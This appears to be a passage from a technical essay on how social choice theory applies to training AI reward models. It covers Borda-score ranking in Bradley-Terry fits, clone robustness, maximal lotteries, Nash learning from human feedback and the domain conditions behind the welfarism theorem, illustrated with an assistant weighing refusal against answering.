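The two versions can give very different results. If $x$ and $y$ are the only options on the menu in the kindergarten example, each child's preferred option counts 1 and the other counts 0, so $x$ wins by 4 to 1 and the fifth child dies. The example therefore supports rescaling over all possible alternatives, but for a language model these include every text it could write.

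Some of those texts are terrible, and they affect the ranking even if the assistant would never produce them. In the original lock example, B won with 1.07 against 1 each for A and C. We can add a response F, with utility vector (−9, 4, 3), that tells the user to smash a window, which would end in a serious injury. The user's scale then runs from −9 to 6, so the differences among A, B and C on that scale shrink to a third of their former size. A now wins with 1.67, against 1.47 for B and 1 for C. A developer who wanted the assistant to refuse could get that result by adding F to the list.

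Peitler and Schlag raise this worry about a rival theory in which the planner supplies the set of relevant outcomes. They warn that a planner could handpick the set to justify nearly any decision. Their own axioms determine whether the menu or the full set of alternatives fixes the scale, but someone still has to specify the possible alternatives.

A second problem is that rescaling gives everyone's scale the same length, however little they have at stake. If the operator's utility for a refusal in the lock example rises from 3 to 3.001, rescaling turns this tiny preference into a full point for A, and A wins by 2 to 1.07.

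Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, openly accept this kind of consequence. They add an impartiality condition to Harsanyi's axioms, under which two lotteries tie if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength between them and everyone else is indifferent. They measure strength on the rescaled utilities, and say that this treats people as if they had equal capacities for well-being even if they do not. They defend it as a normative judgement, not an empirical claim. That seems reasonable when a planner has no better way to compare people, but much less so when the planner knows that the operator barely cares.

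Whether relative utilitarianism rejects welfarism depends on which numbers we call utilities. If utilities are the rescaled numbers, the rule adds them, so one ordering of utility vectors fixes every ranking. The rule then satisfies independence, but its domain is restricted to utility functions that run from exactly 0 to 1. Karni and Weymark say that their version is welfarist only from the perspective of the observer who chose the scale, and not with respect to an objective measure of well-being, if there is one. A developer can therefore keep a single ordering by redefining utility, but a person's utility for a response will then depend on which other responses are on the list.

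### Reward models rank by Borda score

Relative utilitarians break independence on purpose. Developers who train reward models with the Bradley-Terry formula usually break it too, intentionally or not, because the standard fit ranks responses by their Borda scores.

To prove this, take one prompt with $m$ candidate responses, and suppose that annotators compare every pair equally often. Let $p(x \succ y)$ be the share of comparisons between $x$ and $y$ that $x$ wins, and count a comparison of $x$ with itself as half a win. The fit is *unconstrained* if it can give each response any score, whatever the scores of the others. Writing $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ for the logistic function, training looks for the scores $r$ that minimise

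$$-\sum_{x \neq y} p(x \succ y)\,\log \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x r(x)^2.$$

The last term is a small penalty on large scores, with $\lambda > 0$. It guarantees exactly one best fit, even if some response never wins a comparison. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives

$$\sum_y p(x \succ y) = \sum_y \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big) + \lambda\, r(x)$$

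for every response $x$. (Both sums include $y = x$, which adds one half to each side.) The left side is $m$ times the Borda score of $x$. The right side is $f(r(x))$, where

$$f(t) = \sum_y \sigma\big(t - r(y)\big) + \lambda t$$

is the same function for every response. Since $f$ is strictly increasing, one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score, and equal Borda scores mean equal rewards.

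The result is old, and Halpern and colleagues trace the equation without the penalty to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who assumed the Bradley-Terry model. The proof above doesn't need that assumption, so it also covers people who disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, stated the theorem for reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also give a formula that shows how close the method is to relative utilitarianism. If people always choose what they prefer, a response's Borda score is, up to the treatment of ties, the average share of candidates that people like less. Both methods rescale each person's utilities using the other outcomes. Relative utilitarianism uses the distance from the person's worst outcome to their best, and the Borda score uses the person's rank order.

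### How a third response changes the winner

Suppose five stakeholders judge the three answers to the lock question in two rounds of feedback. Between rounds, two of them read about a burglary and change their minds about full instructions. The numbers below measure strength of preference on a common scale.

| Stakeholders | A: refuse | B: answer with a warning | C: answer in full |
|---|---|---|---|
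| Three cautious people, both rounds | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Two others, first round | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Two others, second round | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Each person gives a response one point for every rival they rank below it. In the first round, the three rank A, B, C and the two rank B, C, A, so B beats A by 7 points to 6. In the second round, the two move C to last place, so each of them gives A a point, and A beats B by 8 to 7. Nobody's utility for A or B has changed, so the reversal violates independence. B's total utility is higher than A's in both rounds, by 22 to 17.

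If people always choose the response they prefer, A wins 60% of its comparisons with B in both rounds. But with a negligible penalty, the first-round fit puts B's score about 0.31 above A's, which implies that B wins 58% of its comparisons with A. Each response gets only one score, and B's must be high to account for its winning every comparison with C. In the second round, A also wins every comparison with C, and its score is about 0.41 above B's.

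Later training can magnify these small gaps. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised version, training multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where a larger $\beta$ lets the model move further from its starting point. With $\beta = 10$, the first round raises the odds of B over A by a factor of about 21, and the second raises the odds of A over B by a factor of about 58.

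The two people who changed their minds still prefer B to A. They can get B back by reporting their first-round ranking instead of their new one. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators may have an incentive to misreport in this way. In this example, the incentive exists only because opinions about C affect the ranking of A and B.

The unconstrained fit violates independence, but it satisfies Pareto indifference as long as people's choices depend only on their utilities for the two responses being compared. Suppose each stakeholder's utility for $x$ equals their utility for $y$. Then $x$ and $y$ win equally often against any third response, and each wins half the comparisons between them, so they have the same Borda score and therefore the same reward. This means that for each profile there is an ordering of utility vectors that matches the rewards, but the ordering can change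 with the profile, as it does for relative utilitarianism.

This guarantee can fail in practice. If annotators favour longer answers even when they don't value them more, two responses with equal utilities can get different rewards. The same can happen if the developer compares one response mostly with strong alternatives and the other mostly with weak ones.

Some developers reduce the data to a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fitted model then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. This puts A first in both rounds of the example, but it doesn't restore independence in general, because the ranking of two responses still depends on their contests with other responses.

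### Near-duplicate responses

A language model usually generates the candidates for a prompt, and it may write the same answer many times in slightly different words. In the first round of the example, suppose the sample also contains a paraphrase of C that everyone values exactly as much as C. All five people rank it below B, but only three rank it below A, so B's lead grows from 7–6 to 12–9. If the sample instead contains three paraphrases of B, A wins with 15 points to 14.5 for each version of B. A single fixed ordering of utility vectors prevents both changes, because a new response doesn't alter the utility vectors of the old ones. Exact duplicates don't affect relative utilitarianism either, since they don't change anyone's best or worst outcome.

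Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard way of fitting a reward model is not robust to near-duplicates. To illustrate this, they used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to write descriptions of Paris and to play three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance differently. The reward model gave romance the highest average score on the original descriptions, but art scored highest after they added near-duplicates.

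Their remedy is to weight each response by how unusual it is. They represent responses as points in a space, and each response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. For example, if there are candidates at three corners of a square, the two at opposite corners each get a weight of 0.375 and the one between them gets 0.25. If we add a fourth candidate very close to one of the opposite two, that pair shares a total weight of 0.42, and the other weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The weighted fit is provably robust to near-duplicates if people value nearby responses similarly, and in the Paris experiment it gave about the same average scores with and without near-duplicates.

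Halpern and colleagues note that the repair removes the need to detect duplicates but requires a developer to specify a way of representing responses, a distance between them and a reference space. The developer could easily misjudge which responses count as close. For example, two sets of instructions for opening a lock may be neighbours in the space if they differ by one digit, although only one of them works.

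Procaccia and colleagues also acknowledge limits to their results. Their experiment doesn't measure how common near-duplicates are in real data. Their theory assumes many comparisons for every pair, but an annotator often sees two freshly written responses that nobody will compare again. They suggest grouping similar responses first.

Even a perfect repair would not remove the violation of independence. If A, B and C have equal weights, the weighted fit gives the same ranking as the standard fit, so the two people who move C to last place still change the winner from B to A.

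### When a reward model has limited features

So far each response could have any score. A real reward model has to score responses it has never seen, so it computes scores from features of the text, and adjusting one score changes others. This causes a separate problem, because the model can then rank one response below another that everyone likes less. Ge and colleagues proved this in 2024 for models whose scores are a weighted sum of fixed features. The unconstrained fit can't fail in this way, because a response that everyone prefers to another has a higher Borda score.

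*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure using an example with only one annotator. Suppose the two features are detail and politeness, and the annotator's utility is politeness plus half of detail.

| Response | Detail | Politeness | Annotator's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

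The annotator slightly prefers the third response to the second. The reward model also uses a weighted sum of the features, but the squares of its weights must sum to 1, which limits their overall size. The first response differs from the other two mainly in detail, so the best fit puts almost all the weight on detail to get its comparisons with both right by a wide margin. The model then scores the third response at about −0.01 and the second at 0, which reverses the annotator's preference. In this example the limit on the weights is explicit. Hollender and Kraiczy show that disagreement among several annotators can have a similar effect, because large weights would make the fit very wrong about at least one of them.

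Such a model can also violate Pareto indifference. The annotator would value a fourth response with detail 0.002 and politeness −0.001 exactly as much as the second, but the model would score it higher. So a reward model with limited features may satisfy neither of the conditions the welfarism theorem needs.

Unanimity can still fail with more flexible models. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for scores that are polynomials of any fixed degree, and for simple neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and a suitable limit on the size of their weights. They recover unanimity for weighted sums under suitable assumptions, including that the two options in each comparison are always the same distance apart and that the differences cover all directions in the feature space evenly. The failure theorems show that bad cases exist but don't establish that they are common. Complete agreement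 is also rare with many annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, since a response could be better on all of them and still get a lower reward.

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, add a separate correction to each response's weighted sum of features. They look for the smallest total correction that makes the ranking respect unanimity and agree with the majority on each pair where that is possible. Suppose three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. A weighted sum can rank them only in that order or its reverse. To put the middle one first and the third one second, we could keep a weight of 1 and add 1.001 to the middle response's score.

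The total correction can stay small if tiny differences in score are enough, but it can grow with the square of the number of responses if a developer requires a fixed minimum difference. In practice, a correction for one response also doesn't help score a new one. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore also propose a method that trades off the size of the corrections against the number of mistakes the weighted sum makes without them. On a dataset of real preferences about deliberation, the resulting model had 16.12% fewer violations of the two requirements than a standard Bradley-Terry fit with the same features.

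A welfarist wouldn't always see fewer violations as an improvement. Unanimity is hard to object to, but agreement with the majority would require the lock assistant to rank A above B in both rounds, since three of the five stakeholders prefer A. Yet B has both the higher total utility and the higher minimum utility.

### Is breadth of support a merit?

The best defence of Borda scores is that they reward responses that many people find acceptable. Halpern and colleagues describe the winner as the compromise that no group strongly opposes. This works well in the first round of the lock example, where B is everyone's first or second choice and A is the last choice of two people. Critics reply that such a rule favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate, but a developer who must set one default for everybody might accept that.

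A result from Siththaranjan and colleagues also supports the defence. They show that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if, roughly, people's departures from the average follow the same pattern for every response and are statistically independent across responses. If that holds, Borda's violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives does no harm to someone who wants to maximise average utility.

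It often won't hold. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants whose users are mostly well off. The majority slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, while a minority need the information badly. Suppose the majority is 80% of users and there are two candidate responses, one that mentions the grant and one that doesn't. The response that doesn't mention it wins 80% of the comparisons.

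The students might also rank other responses. If the low-income students put four of these between the original two, and the other students put none there, the response that mentions the grant gets the higher Borda score. Each low-income student then puts it five places above its rival, while each of the others still puts it one place below. With three such responses, the original two would tie. The extra responses help in this case because they provide evidence of how much the minority cares, which is the same reason relative utilitarians give for using other outcomes.

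But it shouldn't matter whether the language model wrote three responses of that kind or four, since the fourth could be a paraphrase of the third. Halpern and colleagues make a similar point about near-duplicates, whose number depends on sampling and filtering as much as on what people want. We can infer how strongly someone feels from a rank only if the spacing of the candidates between two responses reflects differences in value. Nobody checks this when a model generates the candidates.

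This makes the violation of independence in reward-model training harder to defend than the one in relative utilitarianism. A relative utilitarian has to name the best and worst outcomes, and other people can object to the choice, as they might object to including the response about smashing a window. The candidate set has a similar influence in the usual training procedure, but nobody has to justify how it was chosen. A developer who wants to rely on breadth of support could choose the candidates deliberately, for example by including a fixed number of responses for each substantive position, and then check whether another reasonable choice changes the ranking.

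## The case against requiring an ordering

A planner can consider only utilities and still not have an ordering. The welfarism theorem assumes that every social ranking is an ordering, and the standard proof relies on transitivity each time it replaces one outcome with another. A reward model meets this assumption because its numerical scores rank all the responses it evaluates.

A planner can do without an ordering by leaving some pairs unranked. Suppose the planner ranks one outcome above another only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. In the original lock example, what helps the user harms the bystander, so the planner doesn't rank any of the three responses above another. They aren't tied either. A response with utilities (2.9, 2.9, 2.9) ranks below B, which has (3, 3, 3), but neither ranks above or below a refusal. If unranked pairs were tied, both would tie with the refusal,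 and transitivity would make B tie with a response that is worse for everyone. The planner's rule is transitive, but it gives a developer no guidance when people disagree.

### Majority cycles

Majority rule compares every pair, but it isn't transitive. Suppose three new stakeholders judge the answers to the lock question. The first is cautious, the second wants the information and likes the warning, and the third would rather get a refusal than a lecture.

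| Response | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: refuse | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B: answer with a warning | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C: answer in full | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, persons 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and persons 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, called a *majority cycle* or Condorcet cycle, even though each person's own ranking is transitive.

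Majority rule uses only utilities, and it satisfies Pareto indifference and independence. The only reason the welfarism theorem doesn't apply to it is that its rankings aren't always orderings. It also treats people equally, but in a weaker sense than a single ordering would allow. The three utility vectors contain the same numbers in different places, so any single ordering that satisfies anonymity must tie them. Nebel argues that impartiality doesn't require this tie, only that the choice stay the same if people trade places in the same way in every outcome.

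### Choosing from a menu

A planner has to choose something, but doesn't have to rank everything. Nebel therefore replaces the social ordering with a *choice function*, which takes any finite menu of outcomes and returns the acceptable ones. There must be at least one. Write $c_U(S)$ for the outcomes that are acceptable from menu $S$ in profile $U$, and $U(S)$ for the set of their utility vectors on that menu before any choice. A rule is welfarist in this broader sense if a single choice function $c^*$ for menus of utility vectors satisfies

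$$x \in c_U(S) \quad \text{if and only if} \quad U(x) \in c^*(U(S))$$

for every profile $U$, menu $S$ and outcome $x$ in $S$.

Call an outcome *redundant* if another outcome on the menu has the same utility vector. (This is narrower than the sense used for relative utilitarianism, which involved lotteries.) Nebel's theorem uses four conditions:

- **Pareto indiscriminability:** if two outcomes on a menu have the same utility vector, either both are acceptable or neither is.
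- **Redundant contraction:** removing redundant outcomes, while keeping at least one with each utility vector, doesn't make a remaining acceptable outcome unacceptable.
- **Redundant expansion:** when we add redundant outcomes, the previously acceptable outcomes either all stay acceptable or all become unacceptable.
- **Independence:** if two profiles give the outcomes on a menu the same utilities, the same ones are acceptable.

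The first condition isn't enough within a profile. Let D again be the response with its warning at the end, with the same utility vector as B. Suppose a developer accepts all three responses when B, C and D are available, and both C and D when only those two are. When the choice is between B and C, however, the developer accepts only B. The developer never favours B over D directly, but treats them differently when C is the alternative. Redundant contraction rules this out, because removing D from the set of three makes C unacceptable.

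The first three conditions are equivalent to welfarism within each profile. To see why, suppose menus $S$ and $T$ have the same utility vectors, and that $x$ in $S$ has the same vector as $y$ in $T$. Merging the menus adds only redundant outcomes to each. Some outcome on the merged menu is acceptable, so by Pareto indiscriminability an outcome in $S$ with the same vector is acceptable from the merged menu. By contraction, that outcome is also acceptable from $S$ alone. Since it is acceptable from both menus, expansion implies that every outcome acceptable from $S$ is acceptable from the merged menu. So if $x$ is acceptable from $S$, it is acceptable from the merged menu, and by Pareto indiscriminability so is $y$. By contraction, $y$ is acceptable from $T$.

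To connect different profiles, the proof copies utility vectors onto outcomes outside both menus and uses independence. This requires an unrestricted domain and enough outcomes, either infinitely many or more than there are possible utility vectors. The earlier example of ten people and a seven-point scale has 282 million possible vectors, which is fewer than the number of six-letter strings, so a language model has enough outcomes. With too few outcomes, the full menu might contain no redundant ones, and the conditions would not link choices from that menu across profiles.

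### A few severe harms against many slight ones

Nebel's main example comes from a debate about when small harms add up. Many people think we should save one person from a severe impairment rather than any number from a slight one. But they may also think that enough moderate impairments outweigh a severe one, and that enough slight impairments outweigh the moderate ones. No ordering can fit all three judgements.

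Suppose a developer has three policies for eight people:

| Policy | Person 1 | Persons 2 and 3, each | Persons 4 to 8, each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 1 | 2 | 15 |
| Q | 0 | 3 | 2 | 16 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 3 | 17 |

The sum favours R and the minimum favours P. Nebel considers a rule based on a view held by the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. A person's harm under a policy is how far their utility falls below the highest they could get from any policy on the menu. In this version, a harm counts only if it is at least half as large as every harm that someone else would suffer under another policy on the menu. The rule adds up the harms that count under each policy and chooses the policy with the smallest total.

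With all three policies available, P costs persons 2 and 3 two points each and persons 4 to 8 one point each. The one-point harms don't count, because person 1 would lose 3 points under Q or R. P therefore has a total of 4. The other totals follow in the same way:

| Menu | P | Q | R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q and R | 4 | 3 | 7 | Q |
| P and Q | 4 | 3 | not available | Q |
| Q and R | not available | 5 | 4 | R |
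| P and R | 0 | not available | 3 | P |

From pairs of options, the rule chooses Q over P, R over Q, and P over R, so no ordering produces these choices. Yet the rule satisfies all of Nebel's conditions if the threshold is one half for every profile. Independence allows the choice between Q and R to depend on P when P is also available.

That dependence is hard to justify. If a law forbids P in one country, the developer must choose R there and Q elsewhere, although nobody's utilities have changed. When P is available, the loss to persons 4 to 8 under Q is ignored because person 1 loses far more than they do. That seems a poor reason to ignore them when choosing between Q and R, since person 1 gets 0 under both.

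Voorhoeve's own reply is to describe the options more finely, so that "Q when P is available" and "Q when P isn't available" are different outcomes. One ordering can then produce all the choices. But if the two versions of Q have the same utility vector, and the two versions of R do too, Pareto indifference requires ties that contradict those choices. Keeping the ordering this way therefore means giving up welfarism, unless the availability of P itself affects someone's utility.

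### Maximal lotteries

In a majority cycle, whatever response we choose, a majority prefers another. One solution is to choose a lottery over responses. Let the margin $M(x,y)$ be the share of people who prefer $x$ to $y$ minus the share who prefer $y$ to $x$. A lottery $p$ is a *maximal lottery* if, for every lottery $q$,

$$\sum_{x,y} p(x)\,q(y)\,M(x,y) \geq 0.$$

A lottery $p$ over responses is maximal if, for every lottery $q$, people on average prefer a response drawn from $p$ to one drawn from $q$ at least as often as the reverse. We only need to check this for each $q$ that always gives the same response. A maximal lottery always exists, by von Neumann's minimax theorem for two-player games.

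In the lock cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by a margin of 1/3. If the lottery picks A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$, its average margin against A is $(c-b)/3$, because C beats A and A beats B. Its margins against B and C are $(a-c)/3$ and $(b-a)/3$. None of these margins can be negative, so $c \geq b$, $a \geq c$ and $b \geq a$, which means all three probabilities are 1/3.

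When the margins differ, each response in a three-way cycle has a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. If one response beats every other by a majority, the maximal lottery chooses it with certainty. In the earlier example with five stakeholders and two rounds of feedback, refusing beats both other responses in each round. People who change their minds about answering in full therefore can't change the winner, although they did under Borda scores. But like other methods that follow the majority, the maximal lottery then chooses refusing even though answering with a warning has higher total utility.

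Under the lottery, a response's chance of being chosen still depends on people's opinions of the other responses. If all three people in the lock cycle come to rank C last, A is certain to win, whereas before it had the same chance as B, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B. Exact duplicates cause no trouble, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates can affect the lottery however similar they are. A tiny difference is enough to change which of two almost equally good responses someone prefers.

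### Training a model towards a lottery

No reward model can represent a majority cycle, since A's score can't be above B's, B's above C's and C's above A's. With equal margins, the best fit gives all three the same score, so small imbalances have a large effect. Suppose 340 of 1,000 people share person 1's ranking, and 330 share each of the others. Refusing then has the highest Borda score, and a model trained hard enough on the rewards will almost always refuse. The maximal lottery's probabilities stay nearly equal, at 34% for A, 32% for B and 34% for C.

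*Nash learning from human feedback* avoids the single score. In this method, introduced by Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, a developer first trains a *preference model*, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the chance that a random person prefers the first. Two players then each choose a policy, and each player's payoff is the chance that people prefer their policy's response. The method looks for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

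$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by switching. For a single prompt with finitely many responses, and no penalty for drifting from the starting model, the solution is a maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that this still holds for data on people's choices if indifferent people pick at random.

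In practice, the language model writes one response and an opponent writes another. The reward is the preference model's estimate for the pair, so it depends on both responses. In one version, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the starting model. Munos and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, this version approaches the equilibrium of the game with a drift penalty. They also note that, unlike a reward model, an ideal preference model gives the same estimate for a pair whatever other responses were in the data. With limited data, the estimate can still depend on the sample.

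Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the idea by training copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to name a favourite colour. They generated 2,048 comparisons from each of several invented populations. When preferences formed a cycle, the lottery method produced each colour about a third of the time, while ordinary reward training produced green, an arbitrary winner. In another population, two people ranked the colours red, green, blue and three ranked them blue, red, green. Reward training produced red, as the Borda scores predict, but produced blue once the experimenters removed green. The lottery method produced blue both times. The theory's predictions held in a real training run, but the experiment can't show how often real opinions about model behaviour form cycles.

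Munos and colleagues tried their method on text summaries, with another language model as the judge. The judge preferred one version to a reward-trained model about 60% of the time, but they warn that the comparison wasn't fair because the two methods used different learned models. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) later applied Nash learning to image generators, and *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) used the same equilibrium to evaluate AI agents.

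Nash learning doesn't help with every rule that lacks an ordering. The rule about severe harms chooses Q when P, Q and R are all available, but its pairwise choices form a cycle. A method that uses only those choices would give each policy a probability of 1/3.

### Arrow's conditions without transitivity

Lotteries also offer a way around Arrow's theorem. Earlier attempts to avoid it by weakening transitivity had mostly been disappointing. Sen concluded that arbitrary power persists in some form if we give up transitivity but still forbid cycles. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, allow cycles, but they take the outcomes to be all lotteries over a finite set of alternatives.

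Instead of transitivity, they require preferences to be *continuous*, so that small changes in a lottery don't reverse a strict preference, and *convex*. Convexity implies, for example, that if two lotteries are both better than a third, so is any mixture of the two. These conditions guarantee a best lottery in any closed set that contains all its own mixtures. They also make choices consistent in two ways. A lottery acceptable from one set stays acceptable from any subset that contains it, and a lottery acceptable from each of two sets is also acceptable from the set containing both and all mixtures of their members.

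Brandl and Brandt add a technical symmetry condition and allow people to rank the basic alternatives in any way. They then show that Arrow's independence and Pareto conditions are compatible with anonymity only if each person prefers whichever lottery is more likely to give the alternative they like better. For people with such preferences, exactly one anonymous rule satisfies the conditions. It compares two lotteries by their average majority margin, and its best lotteries are the maximal lotteries.

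They illustrate the rule with 100 delegates and four budget proposals. Proposal A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. The fourth proposal loses heavily to A and C and gets no weight. By the formula for three-way cycles, A and B each get a weight of 1/6 and C gets 2/3. The delegates can divide the money in these proportions, so the weights needn't be chances. Education gets 40% of the budget under A, 30% under B and 20% under C, so its share of the combined budget is 25%.

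The result depends on a strong assumption about individuals. Someone who ranks C over B over A must prefer a 51% chance of C and a 49% chance of A to getting B for certain, even if A would be a disaster and C is barely better than B. The user in the example for Harsanyi's theorem violates this assumption, because that user was indifferent between B and a lottery with only a 40% chance of C.

Even one person's preferences can now form a cycle. Suppose nine responses are numbered from worst to best, and three lotteries each give equal chances to three of them: 2, 4 and 9; 1, 6 and 8; and 3, 5 and 7. The first lottery has a 5/9 chance of giving a better response than the second, as does the second against the third and the third against the first. Brandl and Brandt show that if people and society must instead have expected-utility preferences, anonymity and Arrow's conditions are compatible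 only when each person divides the alternatives into at most two classes, such as good and bad. The rule is then approval voting, at least with four or more alternatives.

### Can someone exploit a cycle?

The classic objection to cyclic preferences is the *money pump*, a series of trades that each look attractive but together leave you worse off. Suppose the assistant in the lock cycle starts with B, and each change of response takes 0.1 points from every person. Persons 1 and 3 gain a point each from a switch to A, so a majority approves it. Persons 2 and 3 then approve a switch to C, and persons 1 and 2 approve a switch back to B. Everyone then has the original response but is 0.3 points worse off. A developer that updates its model whenever most annotators prefer the new version could cycle through versions in the same way.

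Brandl and Brandt mention the economist Peter Fishburn's reply that the money pump imposes transitive thinking about money on preferences that aren't transitive. This doesn't help much here, because after three votes all three people would prefer never to have started. Brandl and Brandt's own reply is better: the money pump offers the responses in pairs, but if every lottery over them is available from the start, the group can choose the maximal lottery and has no reason to exchange it later.

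This works only if people accept the result of the draw. If the lottery picks B, two of the three still prefer A and could demand a change. Users can also get around the lottery if the assistant draws afresh each time, since someone who asks five times has an 87% chance of getting full instructions at least once. The developer could draw once per user instead, but then has to tell some people that they were refused by chance while others got an answer.

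*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) defends randomising on the grounds that a policy which always gives the same response can't capture a lack of consensus. This is persuasive when a developer knows only people's rankings, since the cycle gives no reason to favour any of the three responses, but less so when the developer also knows how much people care. If person 3's utility for C rises from 3 to 9, the majority margins and the maximal lottery stay the same, but the sum of utilities clearly favours C. A utilitarian who can compare these utilities therefore has an ordering and doesn't need a lottery.

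## Are possible preferences over model behaviour varied enough for the theorem?

Someone who accepts Pareto indifference, independence and the need for an ordering can still doubt that the welfarism theorem applies to model behaviour, because its proof also assumes an unrestricted domain. If preferences over model behaviour can't vary enough to satisfy that assumption, the proof may not hold.

### What a domain is

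A domain specifies which preference profiles a rule must handle, whatever people actually prefer. Le Breton and Weymark (2002), in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, explain that Arrow imagined society choosing its rule before knowing what people prefer. AI developers are often in this position.

A survey gives a developer only one profile, so it can't show whether the rule must handle every other profile. A profile missing from one survey could turn up in the next. Surveys still provide indirect evidence. If one person sincerely prefers a refusal to full instructions and another prefers the reverse, both preferences are possible. If thousands of people's answers fit a pattern, that is evidence, though not proof, that other people's answers will fit it too. A developer who plans to survey new groups also has to allow for new combinations of people, such as a group made up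 entirely of people whose preferences were rare in the first survey.

### Free triples, chains and bridges

The theorem needs much less variety than an unrestricted domain provides. Bordes and colleagues prove a version for restricted domains, and they credit Weymark (1998), in *Welfarism on economic domains*, with an independent proof of the same extension. Their version uses four definitions:

- A pair of outcomes is *trivial* if at least one stakeholder ranks it the same way in every profile in the domain.
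- Three outcomes form a *free triple* if the stakeholders could have assigned any utilities at all to them.
- Two pairs are *connected* if a chain of free triples leads from one to the other, with each triple sharing two outcomes with the next.
- A domain is *saturating* if it has at least two non-trivial pairs and all its non-trivial pairs are connected.

Trivial pairs need a further condition. For every trivial pair $a$ and $b$, and every profile in the domain, there must be a third outcome $c$ that forms a non-trivial pair with each of them. The domain must also contain a profile in which $a$ and $b$ keep their utility vectors and $c$ has the same vector as $a$. Bordes and colleagues call a saturating domain with this property *less strongly saturating*. They prove that on such a domain, any social welfare functional that satisfies Pareto indifference and independence is welfarist.

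The proof starts with a single free triple. The original theorem applies there, so one ordering of utility vectors determines the ranking of those three outcomes. If two free triples share a pair, that pair can have any two utility vectors, so the same ordering must apply to both triples. The chains then extend this ordering to every non-trivial pair.

For a trivial pair, we can use $c$ to compare $a$ with $b$, because $c$ ties with $a$ and the common ordering already ranks $c$ against $b$. The stand-in in the original proof plays a similar role.

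These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Le Breton and Weymark give an example for Arrow's theorem in which one pair of outcomes belongs to no free triple. Whenever someone strictly prefers the first outcome of that pair to the second, a third outcome lies between them in that person's ranking, so transitivity still determines the social ranking of the pair.

### Cakes and scales

Bordes and colleagues point out that when a single good, such as a cake, is divided among people who each want only a larger share for themselves, each person's ranking of the possible divisions is fixed. Every pair of divisions is then trivial, so there are no free triples.

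Suppose a planner ranks divisions of a cake between two people by the weight of the smaller slice, ignoring utilities. This rule satisfies independence, and it satisfies Pareto indifference because two different divisions never give both people the same utilities. But it isn't welfarist, because it can rank the same two utility vectors in opposite orders. In one profile, a 10/90 split has the utility vector (1, 3) and an even split has (2, 2), so the rule ranks (2, 2) higher. In another, an even split has (1, 3) and a 90/10 split has (2, 2), so it ranks (1, 3) higher.

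The cake example doesn't apply to an assistant's responses, because everyone judges the same response. A more realistic worry is that people disagree only about how strict the assistant should be. Suppose each person has a favourite level of strictness and likes a response less the further it is from that level in either direction. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. Nobody with these preferences ranks the answer with a warning below both the refusal and the full answer, so the three responses don't form a free triple.

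The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority rule always produces an ordering if preferences are single-peaked and the number of people is odd. The majority cycle in the lock example arose only because the third person put the warning last.

On this domain, majority rule satisfies Pareto indifference and independence and always produces an ordering, but we can derive that it isn't welfarist. In the cycle, the three responses had the utility vectors (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3). People with single-peaked preferences can produce any two of these vectors in one profile, one for the refusal and one for the answer with a warning, but not all three. Across such profiles, majority rule ranks the first vector above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first. Because these rankings form a cycle, no single ordering of utility vectors can match them all. A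 developer who was sure that disagreement ran along a single scale could therefore follow the majority without giving up any of the theorem's other conditions.

This escape is fragile. Bossert and Weymark (2006), in *Social Choice*, discuss preferences in which each person has an ideal point and prefers whatever is closest to it. In one dimension these preferences are single-peaked, but with several dimensions, such as strictness, length and tone, they form a saturating domain. So do expected-utility preferences over lotteries on three or more outcomes. *Social Choice* also describes a result by the economist James Redekop, which implies that part of such a domain escapes Arrow's theorem only if it allows very little diversity. These results are about people's rankings, not their utilities, but they suggest that a developer should ask on how many independent dimensions people disagree.

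### When utilities are linear in features

Theories of reward models often describe a response $x$ by a list of numbers, its feature vector $\phi(x)$, and assume that stakeholder $n$'s utility is a weighted sum of these features:

$$u_n(x) = \theta_n \cdot \phi(x).$$

Suppose the domain allows every stakeholder to have any list of weights $\theta_n$. The derivations below apply the definitions of free triples and bridges to this domain.

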